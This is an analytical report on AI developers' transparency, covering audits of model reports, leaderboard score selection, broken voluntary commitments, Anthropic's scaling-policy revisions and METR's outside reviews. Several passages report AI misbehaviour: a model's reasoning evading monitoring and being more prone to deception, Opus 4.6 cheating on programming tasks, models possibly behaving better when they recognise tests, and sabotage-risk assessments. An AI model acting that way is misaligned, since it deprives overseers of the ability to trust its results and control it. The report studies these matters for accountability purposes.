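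*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviews the reports that developers released with 186 models, along with 248 later sources, most by outsiders. It covers seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. On each subject, a report scored 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result without much explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' work 2.64.

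The gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality. The researchers found the outside studies by searching for work on these subjects, so most had something detailed to report, whereas a developer scored zero for every subject it left out. Outsiders do cover much of what developers leave out, particularly on bias and harmful content. But they cannot measure a developer's energy use or find out what it pays its data workers without the company's help, and only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour.

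Reuel and colleagues' figures also show that more reports did not bring more detail on these subjects. The reports released with 17 models in 2022 averaged about 0.84, compared with about 0.55 for 74 models in 2024 and about 0.42 for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Different developers entered the sample over time, which could explain some of the decline, but the researchers also found less detail in successive reports from Meta, Google and Anthropic.

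In interviews, ten people involved in building or evaluating models gave some reasons for the gaps in reporting. One said that evaluations often went ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact because they did not want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these motives are, but they suggest that some gaps exist because companies chose not to disclose information. Other gaps exist because nobody has a good way to measure the subject.

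Information about what happens after release is also patchy. For Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 documents by or about 13 developers. They checked 19 reporting activities, according to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur. Developers report child sexual abuse material, for example, but the prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown. Regulators would therefore lack the basic figures they need to judge safeguards by their results, as Prat's theory recommends.

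Smaller developers have similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's design, test scores and computing needs, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* likewise found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

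### Scores depend on what researchers ask

Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models. xAI scored about 80%, although it had tied for last in the Stanford index with 14 out of 100. The two projects scored different models and used different criteria. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and serious risks, and only 5% to hardware, software and energy use. In the Stanford index, all questions count equally, and about a third concern data, computing power and other resources, on which xAI disclosed almost nothing.

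Scores may also depend on the scoring method. Mamirov and colleagues gathered documents with an online search service, then had three language models vote on whether the documents covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. The process cost less than $3 for all 50 models, so researchers could repeat it whenever a company releases something. But when Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent, it sometimes retrieved irrelevant material that looked relevant, and experts still had to check its work. A fully automated score could therefore be too generous.

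Other scorecards from 2026 produce different rankings again. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores nine developers on what they disclose about their models after release. OpenAI came first with 23 of 37 points and Meta last with eight. Yet two of Meta's small Llama 3.2 models tied for third among 39 models in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector that includes 21 questions based on the EU AI Act's documentation rules. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed to comply with the Act, came first.

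Every company earned the Stanford index's point for publishing a log of changes to its model, but the average score in *Silent Updates* was 44%. A company can publish a change log that omits the changes its customers most need to know about, so a regulator would learn more from the answers to individual questions than from a total score.

### Why page counts mislead

Even long reports can contain few answers. In 2025 the G7 countries launched a voluntary reporting scheme under the Hiroshima AI Process, with 39 questions about how organisations manage AI risks. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 submissions, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, and about a third referred readers back to earlier answers instead of answering each question in full.

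Some links added useful detail, but others were given in place of an answer. The companies could also edit the linked pages later, which would make it hard to tell what they had originally claimed. Bogen and colleagues noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have and referred readers to their own documents.

Many submissions described testing programmes without giving error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate measures already in use from those that were only planned. This was partly because many questions were about whether an organisation did something, so it could answer yes and add a general description. The scheme also let each organisation decide whether to describe a particular model or its overall policies, which made the answers hard to compare.

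Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers had grown longer, partly because the researchers asked for more specific information, but also because companies now explained why they would not disclose something. Anthropic described the information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 questions. Google wrote a paragraph about why it would not reveal its computing power, citing trade secrets and security.

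Software fills in some of the text in these reports automatically. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face from October 2022. Only 639 had a section on environmental impact, and in about 85% of those the wording matched a template that model-building software had filled in. These sections could still contain useful figures, but their presence does not show that the developer had thought about the subject.

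Leading developers' documents also cover different subjects, as Mamirov and colleagues found when they compared those for five models from 2025.

| Model | Subjects that stood out |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Training data, design, environmental impact and tests for severe risks |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Refusals of harmful requests, resistance to attacks and possible misuse |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Environmental impact, safeguards and how Meta adapted the model |
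| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Outside testing, biological and cyber risks, and deception |
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | Autonomous behaviour, attempts to game tests, and the model's own welfare |

Ranking these documents by length would reward whichever company had chosen the subjects that take longest to describe.

A few lines added to a report can matter more than many pages of results. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. The revision was only slightly longer, but it added an explanation of which alignment tests the company had created after training the model, and a warning that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

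### Publishing only the best score

A company can also mislead readers with an accurate score. On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site combines these votes into a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about two million of these contests and found that the organisers had let a few companies test several versions in private and withdraw any scores they did not want to publish. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

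Suppose that 27 versions are equally good, but chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company tests one version, its score will on average be right. If it tests three and publishes the highest score, that score will on average be between eight and nine points too high. If it tests all 27, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. The published score is a genuine result each time, but readers do not know how many versions the company tested.

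In practice, some versions of a model are better than others, and a company is entitled to release its best one, but the comparison is unfair when a rival has had only one attempt. Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from the leaderboard, which could help them train models to do well on it. When the researchers increased the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

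Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show their model less often than competitors' models. This gave them a motive to find fault, which they disclosed. They also submitted private versions to measure the advantage of doing so. They recommended that the organisers publish every score permanently and limit each company to a small number of private versions, such as three.

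Safety reports can have the same problem. A developer could test several versions of a model, or phrase the test in several ways, and publish only the most reassuring result. Releasing models more often would give it more chances to do this. Readers could judge a result better if the developer stated how many versions and tests it had tried and an outside reviewer could confirm the number.

### Whether the reports are true

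Most of these audits measure whether a company has published information, not whether the information is accurate. Reuel and colleagues said they had not judged whether the evaluations in the reports were sound. A developer could therefore get a full score for describing a badly designed test in detail.

More disclosure about how companies prevent theft of their AI models does not necessarily mean better security. An earlier study of 16 companies that had made safety commitments to the US government, including on security, found that by the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they protected their models. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues credited the index with prompting some of the new disclosures. The companies may have improved their security or only described what they already had. The scores do not show which, because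 the researchers did not inspect the protections.

Bogen and colleagues concluded that the G7 scheme helped participating organisations internally by giving them a structure for finding gaps and deciding who was responsible for what. They relied on submissions, a survey and interviews, so this is weaker evidence than the fall in violations that government inspectors recorded at mines. To find out whether AI reports have a similar effect, researchers would need records of what companies did before and after they began reporting.

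### What companies gain and lose by reporting

Liang and colleagues tested whether documentation attracts users. They chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no model card or a very short one. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for them. The cards averaged nearly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

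Downloads of the models with new cards rose moderately relative to the others. People could learn from the cards what a model was for and how to use it, which would make any product more attractive. The result suggests that developers can gain users by documenting their models, but it provides little evidence about whether they gain any by admitting to serious faults.

When a company publishes bad news about its model, the news can draw public attention, as it did after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The model's system card included a review by AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models. According to The Stack, the institute found that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The day after the release, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model performed better but was also better at avoiding monitoring. Britain's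 AI minister also commented publicly on the findings.

On 9 September, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with "serious alarm", complaining that the new model was harder to audit and more prone to deception. He also accused OpenAI of disclosing too little about an earlier hacking incident and of restricting independent audits, so he was not simply punishing the company for its honesty. Still, the weakness OpenAI had disclosed gave its critics something specific to ask about.

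OpenAI went ahead with the release despite the bad news. The Stack reported that about a day before the model was announced, OpenAI employee Jakub Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI still planned to offer the model to all paying subscribers within days. The company faced critical coverage and a senator's questions, but it kept control of the decision to release.

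This case shows why a developer might hesitate to be candid, though a single case cannot show whether candour drives customers away. A rival that tested less, or published its system card weeks after the launch, would have given journalists less to report on launch day. Similarly, among companies that missed their emissions targets, the only ones that attracted news coverage had admitted the failure. Requiring every developer to publish the results of the same tests at release would reduce this disadvantage, because one developer's worrying result would then appear beside its competitors' results.

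## Whether AI developers kept their published commitments

Since 2023, AI developers have promised governments and the public that they would test their models, publish the results and hold back models they could not make safe. Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise with a deadline, though they can rarely tell what a system card leaves out. When a promised document failed to appear, journalists and campaigners soon noticed, and the company usually published something within a few months. Promises about internal work were harder to check, and companies sometimes rewrote them.

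### Commitments to the White House

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and three other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous behaviour before release, protecting unreleased models from theft, and publishing a report on each significant new model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies using a detailed guide based on the commitments, looking for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%.

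A low score is weak evidence of a broken promise. The companies had promised to protect their models, and some may have done so without describing how. Some of the commitments were vague, and some were better suited to companies that train their own models than to companies that build on other people's. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be more specific, and that companies disclose verifiable information about how they are meeting them.

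The promise to publish a report on each new model was clearer, but it covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" meant July 2023, the promise has covered almost every major model since. If it instead means the time of each new release, a company can release a model slightly weaker than the best available without having to publish a report.

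### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

By March 2026, GovAI counted 12 companies with frameworks like Anthropic's, including Anthropic. At least eight of the 20 Seoul signatories therefore still had no such framework more than a year after the deadline.

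Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which it published on 10 February 2025. The draft applied to unspecified future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date without publicly explaining why. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the lapse, and TechCrunch reported it in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025). xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late. Because xAI had given an exact deadline, outsiders could see that it had broken its promise.

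### Models released before their safety documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. TechCrunch reported the omission in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

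Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, and more detail later that month. Criticism may have hastened the card, but Google had already promised to publish one. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was honouring them, and the letter led to no formal penalty.

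OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". Whether that broke the White House commitment depends on whether the commitment meant the frontier of 2023 or the frontier at the time of each release, since GPT-4.1 was more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023. Outsiders did some of the missing testing. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, found that GPT-4.1 behaved badly more often than an earlier OpenAI model after both were given extra training on insecure code.

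On 14 May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a website showing how its models performed on tests of harmful content, resistance to attacks and factual errors. OpenAI promised to publish safety results more often and to update the hub periodically, but it did not commit to an interval, so outsiders could not tell when an update was overdue. It has continued to publish system cards for its flagship models, including GPT-6 Astra, but these are tied to model releases, so they do not show whether OpenAI has kept its promise to report between releases.

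In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and safety researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI. The company published a card about six weeks later. Their criticism supports Cotra's observation that rival companies read one another's safety documents, but the rivals could not make xAI publish sooner.

Google and OpenAI each justified the delay or omission by putting the model in a category of its own choosing. A rule requiring a card as soon as the public or paying customers could use a model would have left less room for argument.

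### Anthropic's three-day delay

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023 and has since published an unusually full record of its lapses and revisions. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every three months. In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished the latest round of tests three days late. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

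Anthropic gave a broader reason in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), saying that the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more comprehensive tests and better methods. Here an AI developer directly describes the kind of drawback that economists associate with frequent reporting, although the schedule governed testing, not publication. Anthropic also had an interest in blaming the schedule, since it had just missed a deadline. It kept a rule requiring new tests before the six months were up if the computing power behind a model increased enough.

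Anthropic reported three other lapses at the same time:

- It had replaced some of the tasks named in the policy for testing whether a model could work autonomously, without updating the policy.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy described.

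The second lapse was potentially the most serious, because a test that underestimates a model could lead a company to release it with too few safeguards. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. Journalists could see that Google had not published a model card, but they could not have known that Anthropic had left a technique out of an internal test. The public learned of the omission because Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the result.

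Later revisions removed or narrowed some requirements. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the range of potential thieves its security had to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders.

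Anthropic began applying that standard to its models the same month. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger was large numbers of ordinary users bypassing the safeguards. That may be right, but narrowing a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion. Anthropic recorded the change in its public log as "a minor revision".

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

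In earlier versions of its scaling policy, Anthropic in effect promised to stop if safety work fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. GovAI noted that, under an escape clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same capability level without equivalent protection.

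Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to stop. Anthropic (2026) said that the old approach had produced better safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and had encouraged other developers to adopt frameworks, but that three things had gone wrong.

The company had expected to know when a model crossed a danger threshold, but it often could not tell. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.

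Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and it thought the safeguards required at the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, it turned most of the stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It would follow them if its rivals did, or if it had a clear lead.

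Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old promise with a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". Risk reports must discuss any goals the company missed, and about once a year an outside party is to review whether the company followed its own procedures.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were mainly negative at first. They thought Anthropic was now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since doing so would no longer break a promise, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also objected that Anthropic was "grading its own homework", because it set its own goals, judged its own progress and chose its own redactions. They suggested some firm promises it could easily have made,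 such as a minimum number of staff for each goal.

They became more positive after closer study. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He concluded that Anthropic now had almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because it promised to make a good argument and also decided what counted as one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he later admitted that he had been wrong to doubt the new system's reports, since the August one contained much that Anthropic had no obligation to reveal.

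Both judgements can be correct, because the new policy gives outsiders more information and fewer firm promises to hold the company to.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause |
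| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrowed the AI research threshold, required Anthropic to disclose every redaction, and changed who sees the full report and which dates it covers |

The revisions have mixed implications for accountability. The Trust gained powers over outside review, and readers can now at least see where Anthropic has removed something. But Anthropic originally promised to show the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now promises to show it to at least 200 employees and give the other cleared staff a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. The change still matters because the policy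 relies partly on employees to object if Anthropic removes too much from the public version.

Smaller changes are easy to miss unless readers compare versions. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each risk report. By version 3.4, it had dropped the word "separate" and promised only to seek comprehensive internal feedback.

Version 3.4 also let a report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would help it produce more thorough reports without last-minute updates. Its next report, published soon afterwards on 14 August, used the full 30 days, with information up to 15 July.

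Anthropic has kept to the schedule so far. It published the first report under the new policy in February and the second in August, just under six months later, so the third is due by mid-February 2027. The August report has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, which saves readers some of the work of comparing versions.

A serious lapse went unnoticed despite the regular reporting schedule. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a gap in the filters on contractors' conversations lasted eleven months before Anthropic disclosed it, so Anthropic had rated the risk in its February report without taking the gap into account. Regular reports let a developer correct such a rating only after someone has discovered the problem.

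### A threshold that moved before the company reached it

The most important revisions concerned AI that can do AI research. Developers worry that such a system could help build better versions of itself faster than people can make them safe.

Before 2026, the next threshold in Anthropic's policy was a model that could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. It also published a report on the danger of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it released its previous model. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3 of the policy.

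The replacement threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, since researchers might become twice as productive without making progress twice as fast. In July, it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI assistance only made up for a slowdown elsewhere.

These distinctions are reasonable, and Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to define. But Anthropic was redefining the threshold as its models approached it, and would face the consequences if they crossed it.

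The redefinitions did not delay the decision for long. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic first warned in the documents for its planned share sale that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, then stated in a 10 November amendment that it had. It based this statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner pointed out that both statements could be true, but someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important one.

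Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold in July.

Anthropic announced a pause in releases on 30 November to let safety and security work keep up with development, Eadicicco reported. This partial stop was voluntary, as the company had dropped its promise to stop nine months earlier.

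This is some evidence against critics' prediction that the new policy would change nothing about releases. But the old promise also covered training, while the pause applies only to general release. That same month, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also end it without breaking a promise.

### What happened to the roadmap's goals

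Anthropic hoped that public goals would push its departments to work together on safety. The company records every change to these goals, and its *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording and deadlines, so readers can check the company's verdicts against what it first promised. Firms that let their emissions targets disappear offered no comparable record.

| Goal | First deadline | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
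|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for regulating AI | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
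| Build a way to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check that training follows Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Beat outside testers at getting round safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The two April goals were easy to meet. One required Anthropic to begin work, and the other required it to write a document that outsiders cannot read. Anthropic had said beforehand that it was highly confident of meeting both. It had also promised either to set a new goal based on the data report within six weeks or to announce that it would not. It announced that it would not, explaining that other internal processes would keep the work on track.

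Anthropic postponed the secure research environment ten days before the deadline to put more effort into a broad programme of ordinary security improvements. It judged that this would do more for safety and doubted that isolated networks would be practical within a year or two. If that judgement was right, moving the deadline was better than meeting it. In October the company reported that it had built prototypes and listed the controls it needed, but had set physical security aside for other work.

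Beating outside testers was a harder goal. In February, Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could do this, but it succeeded almost three months early. Across eight questions and three generations of biological weapons filters, its automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

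That is a strong result, though the published comparison covers only biological weapons and the original goal also mentioned chemical ones. Anthropic planned to publish a fuller account later, and outsiders would need it to judge the comparison. The result is also evidence against the idea that goals with target dates always push a company towards easy work, since this was a research problem with an uncertain outcome.

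Anthropic fell short on the constitution goal. The constitution is the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, and the company had promised three main things:

- It would keep the public version up to date. In July it changed the rule, so that the 90 days it had for publishing an update would run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text, instead of from the internal change. It called this a clarification, but it can delay publication.
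- It would regularly check a sample of its training data. It did so at first, then stopped running the checks routinely because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed.
- It would thoroughly test its arguments that its models are safe. It did less of this than it had intended.

Anthropic disclosed all of this, then labelled the goal "retired". Readers of the disclosure can work out that the company missed part of the goal, but someone who looked only at the label might not. The next risk report has to discuss missed goals, so it will show whether Anthropic counts this goal as missed.

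The retirement also left the roadmap without a dated goal for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Anthropic said it was reconsidering which alignment goals would be most useful. Of the five dated goals that remained, two were to publish policy proposals. For one of these, on controlling the pace of AI development, the company promised to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it had decided against one, so it would miss the goal only if it published neither.

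### Progress posts about AI research

OpenAI has also publicly assessed its own progress toward a goal, though the goal concerned capability. In October 2025, its chief executive said the company aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal on time.

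A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gave more evidence for judging that claim. Of the research tasks given to OpenAI's agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

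These figures suggest rapid progress, but they do not establish whether OpenAI had met its goal, because "intern" has no agreed meaning and the agents still needed help with more than half of the tasks in that group. Anthropic's red-teaming goal was easier to assess because the company had decided in advance what it would compare its system with. OpenAI's follow-up is still more useful than an announcement of success alone, since the company published weak results as well as strong ones, and an earlier figure for comparison.

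Meeting OpenAI's goal also does not make the company safer. Faster research may bring forward the dangers that worried Anthropic when it wrote its threshold for automated research. Investors and customers may see a post reporting such progress as good news, while a regulator may see it as a warning.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers similar topics but sets no target. It proposes that developers report how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power, and it gives Anthropic's own figures. A company has less reason to make a figure look better than it is when it has not promised a particular result. If several developers published the same three measures, outsiders could also see whether oversight was keeping up with automation.

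Anthropic's yearly report on its charter is much harder to check. The company assesses itself under five aims, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. The Long-Term Benefit Trust adds a closing commentary, so the report includes a view besides the company's, but the aims are too broad for anyone to tell when Anthropic has missed one.

Anthropic planned to let evaluators from several outside organisations verify the research measurements, working inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with such evaluators. Anthropic has also promised to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could fund these evaluators and protect their independence.

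## What outside reviewers found when they checked the reports

Anthropic has already tried outside review on a smaller scale than the arrangement it described in 2026. Since August 2025 it has shown METR unpublished evidence and let METR comment publicly on its risk reports. In its first three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but by the third it thought the report's evidence was too weak to show this. METR also found errors that readers of the published reports could not have detected.

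### Who controls a review

Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but it must consult its board and get the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. The reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a firm whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, or be relatives, partners or housemates of its staff.

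Reviewers receive the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They assess its evidence and reasoning, explain where they disagree and suggest ways to reduce the risks. Anthropic decides what to remove from the public version, and the reviewers comment on whether the removals are justified. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

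The review may come too late to affect the company's decision. Anthropic's executives have normally approved a report before the board and the Trust receive it. Anthropic sends it to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes to complete reviews earlier in future.

Anthropic has to commission a full review only if two conditions apply. The first is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. GovAI described this condition as "a very high bar". The second is that the public version omits so much that readers could not judge whether they agreed with it. Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold, but it based this partly on what it expected from future models, so it could still decide that no model in its next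 report is highly capable.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review even when the policy does not require one, although that review could be private. According to Constantin, the Trust had not used this power when the August risk report came out. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thought the Trust should at least use it for the next report.

### The first two reviews

METR's first review, from October 2025, covered a pilot report on sabotage in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared, including an uncut copy of the report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams and samples of its test data.

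METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company had not trained the model to conceal its abilities. METR could not publish the answers. It tried to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but completed only one interview before it finished its review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers.

In one answer, Anthropic said that it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

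An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. Someone who read only the published review would underestimate how many problems METR had found.

Some of the remaining issues concerned Anthropic's reasoning. For example, the company had cited how easily the model could be tricked as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, since capable systems can be easy to trick too. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic was overconfident about how much its tests could rule out. METR had taken many of the company's answers on trust, and acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

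METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with the overall conclusion. It agreed with two of the report's four main claims, mostly agreed with a third and was uncertain about the fourth.

METR had two main objections. The model might have behaved better in some tests because it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had not examined this possibility closely enough. Anthropic also had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR said it was more confident that the risk was very low because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

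METR also had its own evidence that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of attempts on one set of long programming tasks. That was probably more than twice the previous model's rate, though METR warned that the comparison was not rigorous. METR also learned privately that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems, and that the model had probably scored lower than the company reported. The lower score was slightly reassuring, but the mistake made METR a little more suspicious that other experiments contained undetected errors.

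Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version. METR read them and concluded that publishing them would have some downside for the company without teaching the public much about the risk, although it thought Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside. Readers still could not see the passages, but METR, as an outside reviewer, told them that the missing text had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

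### The survey behind the February risk report

The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), was more critical. It examines Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not replace even the company's entry-level researchers. The company treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it understood that field best. It therefore argued that the risk from automated research in other fields was also very low for now.

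Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer show whether it was close to replacing a researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on the staff survey, in which it asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold.

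METR's most damaging criticism was about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic would have got the same result whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%. Even unanimous answers could not establish that the risk was very low.

Five employees had initially given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or decided on reflection that the model was less capable than they had thought. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on the employees, but it was concerned that they might feel less free to give a worrying answer in conversation than in a survey. The survey also referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have led people to understate what the model could do. Because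 of its earlier research, METR also doubted that people could accurately judge how AI affects their work.

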